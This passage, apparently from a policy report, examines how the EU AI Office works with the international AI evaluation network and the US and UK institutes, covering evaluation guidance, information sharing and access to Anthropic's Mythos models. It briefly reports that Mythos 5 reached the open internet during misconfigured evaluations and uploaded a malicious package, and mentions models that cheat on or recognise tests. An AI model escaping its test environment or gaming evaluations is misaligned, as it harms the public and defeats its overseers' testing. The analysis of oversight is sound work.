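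The published report is inconsistent about how temperature affected Models E and F. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose while Model F barely changed. The key findings reverse the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats that version. The detailed analysis is probably right, because it gives figures. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures. The advice to tune settings such as temperature for each model before a full test holds either way.

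This matters more to the AI Office than to most other participants, because a company facing a fine over a dangerous capability will look for weaknesses in the test. The Office would have to show that its result did not depend on an arbitrary setting or a misnamed file.

### A new name without "safety"

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where the Network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, talked mainly about trust, which he said would help countries adopt AI and benefit from it.

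The members' explanation is partly convincing. All three joint exercises had been about how to test models well, and the new name describes that work more accurately than the old one. But the Network was also following a trend, as the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) shows. The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" that February, and the American one had dropped the word in June. In 2026 a NIST-run consortium of companies and researchers dropped it too, partly to fit President Trump's AI action plan (The National, 2026).

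American politics probably also played a part in the Network's decision, although the British announcement does not mention it. Belonging to a "safety" network would have been awkward for an administration that was removing the word at home, and the other members had good reason to keep the United States in, since most frontier developers are based there. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) confirmed in February that CAISI was still taking part, with the aim of promoting American interests.

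In February 2026, the network's members published eight points of consensus on AI evaluation, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should have a clear objective, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state uncertainty, write headline findings that non-specialists can understand, and consider different languages and cultures.

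The eight points keep transparency and reproducibility from the 2024 Joint Statement but omit limits on tolerable risk, which were central to making an assessment actionable. The members also listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all, meaning accounts of how what is being measured could lead to real harm. In 2024 they had agreed that assessments should be connected to real-world harms. These differences may reflect the scope of the two texts, since the earlier one was about assessing risk and the later one covers all evaluation, including ordinary capability tests. Even so, the Network's focus had moved from how dangerous a model is towards how to measure any of its properties well.

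### The 2026 guidance

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. The guide, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and organisations that test models for companies and governments. It covers automated evaluations that use existing tests and software, often another language model, to mark the answers.

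Much of the advice is practical. Evaluators should use a few questions to explore how a model behaves, use most of the rest to adjust prompts and settings, and keep perhaps 20 to 30 percent for the final score. They must not look at this last set while adjusting anything, or they will tune the test to the answers. They should check a sample of automated marks against human judgement, keep full records, and read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated or realised it was being tested.

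*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) excludes red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards), tests of agents, assessments by subject experts, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also leaves out how to interpret results. These omissions matter more to the AI Office than what the guide covers, because an evaluator would need the excluded methods most for the systemic risks in the AI Act. For example, a multiple-choice test can start to show whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, but a study of what people can do with the model's help is far more informative.

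The members had reasons to begin with the simpler methods, since new evaluators will probably start there and some of the advice also applies to agents. After the Seoul meeting, they planned further guidance, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is the right priority, but the Network's official advice lags behind the technology. Its members had already tested agents together a year earlier.

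### What the Office contributed in 2026

The AI Office is less visible in the Network's work in 2026 than in 2024 or 2025. The UK coordinated the guide, which is modelled mainly on a set of NIST guidelines and cites them repeatedly. The guide refers to European work twice, in a footnote on the Code of Practice's requirements for valid and reproducible evaluations and in a link to a paper by the Office's staff. UK AISI's February and July accounts of the Network's work that year do not mention a fourth joint exercise in which the Office could have run tests again.

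The Office's safety unit also wrote one of a series of posts by members on questions left open in February. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution, refers readers to the Office's post for advice on the risks an evaluation is testing for. The British round-up in July presented the posts from Singapore, Canada and France but not the Office's, possibly only because of timing. The subject suited the Office well, because a regulator of systemic risk needs to consider how tests relate to harm.

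The AI Office's most substantial publication of the year was a paper in *Science* in February, which nine of its staff wrote with two researchers from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. One of the nine, Luca Massarelli, had also contributed to the joint test of agents. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes the problem as how to learn enough about a model's risks without overburdening its developer. The paper draws on proportionality, a principle of EU law that courts apply in three steps, and turns each step into a criterion for evaluations.

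The first step, suitability, is to check whether an evaluation provides enough information about a specific risk. The second, necessity, is to check whether a similarly informative evaluation would be cheaper or less intrusive. The last, balancing, is to weigh what the evaluation reveals against the burden it causes. Suppose the Office wanted to know whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous virus. A short biology quiz would cost almost nothing but might reveal too little to be suitable. A laboratory study with volunteers would reveal much more, but it would fail the necessity test if experts could learn about as much by marking the model's written instructions. The Office would still have to decide whether the experts' findings justified the time and access needed to obtain them.

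This gives the Office a way to defend its demands when a company calls them excessive. It is also useful abroad, since institutes without legal powers have limited staff and money too. The Network's guide recommends the paper to evaluators who have to set priorities. The method is hard to apply, though, because someone has to judge how informative an evaluation is before comparing it with another, and there may be little evidence for the newest risks. The paper was written in a personal capacity, and the Commission states that it does not commit the AI Office.

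## Dialogues with the American and British institutes

The AI Office also deals with the American and British institutes one to one. It opened a formal dialogue with the American institute in 2024, before the US government changed its policy. It has worked with the British institute mainly through shared projects.

### The 2024 dialogue with Washington

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and commissioners, met in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. The heads of the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) had already briefed each other on their mandates. In Leuven, according to the White House, the two bodies committed to a regular dialogue to exchange scientific information on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), potential risks and future technological trends. The governments hoped this would also help keep their new AI rules from diverging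 too much.

The Dialogue opened at the Department of Commerce in Washington on 11 July 2024, less than four weeks after the Office's units started work. US AISI director Elizabeth Kelly and AI Office director Lucilla Sioli led the technical discussion. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three topics: watermarking and other ways of showing that content is AI-generated, the computing infrastructure that governments use, and "AI for societal good", which in practice meant weather modelling. Academics and civil society groups joined the session on watermarking. Government experts came from bodies including the US Department of Energy and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

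The results were modest. The two sides said they were both interested in exploring tools for watermarking content and tracing its origin, and in promoting those tools in their own work. They also repeated the wish, expressed by leaders in Seoul, for an international network of institutes.

None of the three topics involved testing models for dangerous capabilities, although the Leuven commitment had mentioned benchmarks and risks. This was probably because the Office was only just getting organised. Weather modelling was an easy place to start because the EU and the US already had joint working groups on extreme weather, energy and emergency response. The more lasting follow-up came in the Network, which began four months later with AI-generated content as one of its three tracks.

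### The American change of policy

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and that June US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. In the Network, CAISI wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST, and has promised to keep advocating for US interests there.

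CAISI and the AI Office still need many of the same things, above all reliable tests. But the Office can use test results to enforce the law, and the United States has increasingly treated European technology rules as a trade issue, as The Next Web noted in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. On this view, an American official who helps the Office improve its testing of an American model could be helping the EU fine an American company.

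Cooperation on general methods can continue despite this, because everyone benefits from better statistics and nobody has to share findings about a particular company. The two bodies can still do this work through the Network. Closer cooperation would need new political backing, since the administration that made the Leuven commitment has left office.

### Working with London without a memorandum

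The EU and the UK cooperate on digital policy mainly through dialogue, information sharing and joint work in international bodies, according to Niestadt's *EU-UK digital cooperation* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Online platforms are an exception. In May 2024 DG CONNECT, the department that includes the AI Office, signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for joint training, expert dialogues and studies.

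Niestadt's briefing names no such arrangement for AI, but it lists projects and agreements that the two sides share, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the International AI Safety Report, the Network's work on evaluation and the European standards bodies. The risk-assessment statement that the Office coordinated with the UK in 2024 is another example.

The Ofcom arrangement shows that DG CONNECT and a British body can formally agree to cooperate when both see a use for it. Ofcom, however, is a regulator enforcing a law that resembles the EU's, so the two had similar cases to compare, whereas UK AISI has no law to enforce.

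The UK has been quicker to sign agreements with other countries. On 25 May 2026 ministers were due to sign a memorandum of understanding between UK AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. It provides for sharing information on what frontier models can do, working together on good evaluation practice and possibly exchanging staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October the UK and Canada renewed a similar partnership, which also explores "coordinated evaluations", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A statement of intent with Norway, which covers AI security among other subjects, followed in November.

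Britain's agreement with Germany is the most relevant to the AI Office. The two governments promise to share good practice on evaluation, align research priorities and build expertise through exchanges between their teams, according to the text reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation reflected Germany's membership of the EU and the "competences attributed to the EU AI Office" by the AI Act.

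That reservation is sensible because Germany can learn from UK AISI how to test a model, but the Commission decides whether the model's developer has broken the EU's rules. The statement leaves open whether German officials may pass on to the Office what they learn from the British. If they may not, the Office could miss British findings that the German government already has.

The EU and the UK may soon have a more formal link. At their summit on 20 November 2026, EU and British leaders said they intended to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027, with AI among its subjects (Edwicker, 2026, *What was agreed at the UK-EU Summit?*). Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that it could cover AI safety in particular, but that its structure and function were undecided. The leaders also want to safeguard their "regulatory autonomy",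 which suggests the partnership will involve sharing knowledge more than aligning rules.

### Four levels of engagement

*Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published in Oxford in March 2025 (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues), offers the most detailed plan for what the two bodies could do together. It proposes four levels of cooperation and sorts the bodies' overlapping tasks among them.

| Level | What it means | Example |
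|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Teams from both bodies solve a problem together | Jointly testing models that are already on the market |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to fit the other's | Agreeing which body evaluates which systems |
| Communication | Each informs the other and expects no change in response | Passing on reports of AI incidents |
| Separation | Each acts alone | Testing an unreleased model for sensitive national security threats |

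The same task can appear at several levels, depending on how sensitive it is. For instance, the two bodies could design some evaluations together and keep those that need secret information to themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues favoured collaboration where neither body could solve a problem alone and little of the information was sensitive. They also warned that some joint work would take more time and money than it was worth.

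Coordination could save the Office the most effort. When the brief came out, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the Office had done no technical evaluations. The brief suggested that UK AISI might lead on new testing methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the Office worked on standardising evaluations and building them into regulation. UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be especially useful to the Office and to companies that must comply with the AI Act. The Office would still need staff who understand the British tests well enough to defend them.

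Incident reports also need care because the two bodies may define an incident differently. The brief recommended sending a guide to interpretation with the reports. Without one, readers might not be able to tell whether a rise in British reports meant more incidents or only that the British institute had started counting smaller events.

Some of this has since happened through the Network. The Office and UK AISI ran cyberattack tests together in 2025, and the Network's members have agreed on common evaluation practices. The brief also recommended that the two bodies sign a memorandum as a first step towards making their results comparable, and suggested that they jointly pay for researchers to rotate between them. Australia now has a memorandum and the prospect of staff exchanges.

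### Sharing findings with a regulator

The brief mentions that the Office is a regulator but contains little on how this affects information sharing. The Office's regulatory role may be the main obstacle to closer work with UK AISI, because the British institute depends on companies agreeing to share information. For example, Google DeepMind shares technical information on frontier capabilities and emerging security risks with the institute under an agreement with the UK government.

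Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies may hold back information from an institute that shares it too widely, if no law obliges them to provide it. The same argument applies to sharing information with the AI Office. If UK AISI found that an unreleased model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks were easy to get around, and told the AI Office, the Office might demand documents from the developer. In the worst case, the Commission might fine the developer. The developer would then have a good reason to show UK AISI less next time, and UK AISI could do nothing about it.

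Thurnherr wrote about sharing information with the whole Network and was concerned mostly with leaks to competitors and hostile states. Thurnherr sorts information into three groups by how freely an institute should share it, based on whether it may contain a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could help others build more capable systems or threaten national security.

Institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and the results for models already on the market. They should normally withhold results for unreleased models, access to those models and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, although they might share some of this with a trusted partner.

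The middle group is harder to handle when a regulator is involved. Better security can prevent an accidental leak to a rival, but it can't stop a regulator from acting on what it learns, because that is the regulator's job. The Office could hardly promise to ignore a British finding, even if it promised to keep it secret.

The worry about companies is based on their incentives, however, and there is some evidence against its strongest version. According to the European Commission, before the AI Office had enforcement powers, it received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical dialogues with them about compliance. Most of the relevant providers had also signed the Code of Practice. So companies do talk to a regulator, although these companies already had legal obligations and knew that enforcement was coming.

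UK AISI could also avoid much of the problem fairly simply, by telling the Office how it tests for a danger but not what it found in a particular model. The Office could then use its own powers to get access from the developer and run the test itself. This duplicates some work, but the Office would probably want its own results before acting anyway, and Thurnherr points out that having several institutes check the same finding can be useful. The method works less well before a model's release, when the Office's powers are weakest and an early warning would be most valuable.

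### Access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models tested these arrangements in 2026. In April the company announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave it to a small group of American companies instead of releasing it to the public. UK AISI published its own test results within six days, according to Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later the British government wrote to business leaders about the danger.

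UK AISI already had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to evaluate their models. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work on Mythos. She named France, Germany and Canada among the "middle powers" the UK would work with on AI security.

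The EU waited longer for access. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 model. The Commission welcomed the offer and wanted something similar from Anthropic, but its spokesperson could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or DG CONNECT would receive it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with the Parliament, citing short notice. The Commission's spokesperson then said that once the Office's powers took effect in August, it would ensure access "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

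Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, but the Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model in the series. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about a week earlier. The day before the confirmation, Anthropic had disclosed that four models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

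The five-month gap between the British results and the European tests is striking, but the comparison is rough because UK AISI tested the preview in April and ENISA tested a different model in September. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. The Next Web noted that the configuration could affect the results, since Anthropic has also released a version with different safeguards. ENISA is also a cybersecurity agency, without a record of testing frontier models comparable to UK AISI's.

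The British, who had a standing agreement, staff and a simulated network ready to use, got voluntary access quickly, as did ENISA with GPT-6 Astra. The lack of a legal order alone therefore cannot explain the delay over Mythos. Part of the explanation may be that Mythos had never been generally available, which made access a bigger favour to ask than access to a model OpenAI was releasing anyway. The EU got each model when its developer was willing to provide it, which is a poor basis for supervising a dangerous model.

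The contribution of the AI Office's new powers is less clear. ENISA gained access to Mythos about a month after the powers took effect, and the Commission had openly mentioned them during the negotiations. But Anthropic had agreed in principle before August, and the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. The prospect of a legal demand probably helped. However, The Next Web described the arrangement as voluntary, so the case is not evidence of how well a compulsory evaluation would work.

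Farrell, who works on EU policy at Pour Demain, argued in April that Europe needed both British expertise and EU law. Farrell also interpreted the AI Act as giving the Office some oversight of a model before release if the developer plans to offer it in the EU. This interpretation would narrow the Act's largest gap, but the summer's incidents have shown how much people dispute the law's reach.

UK AISI's published results were useful to the EU in the meantime. From April, EU officials could read that Mythos was able to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, and could start warning companies and public bodies. Publication also avoided the problem of confidential sharing, because the Office received only public information. A published summary is much less useful for enforcement, because the Office would need to know the settings used, see the failures and check the safeguards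 on the version that Europeans might use.

ENISA's results could eventually fill that gap, because the agency supports DG CONNECT. But it is still unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

### The information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its own powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

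In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office had first read the documents the two companies published voluntarily and judged them insufficient. The doubts about whether the AI Act covers these incidents may soon matter in practice. On 4 December the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were likely to face EU investigations.

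The requests also matter for the Office's relations with London. Virkkunen said that they dealt with security, the monitoring of how people use models, and "external evaluation". A company that answers fully about external evaluation may have to describe what UK AISI found when it tested the company's models. The Office could then learn of those findings without UK AISI breaking any confidence. But if developers come to expect this, they may be less willing to invite UK AISI to test their models.
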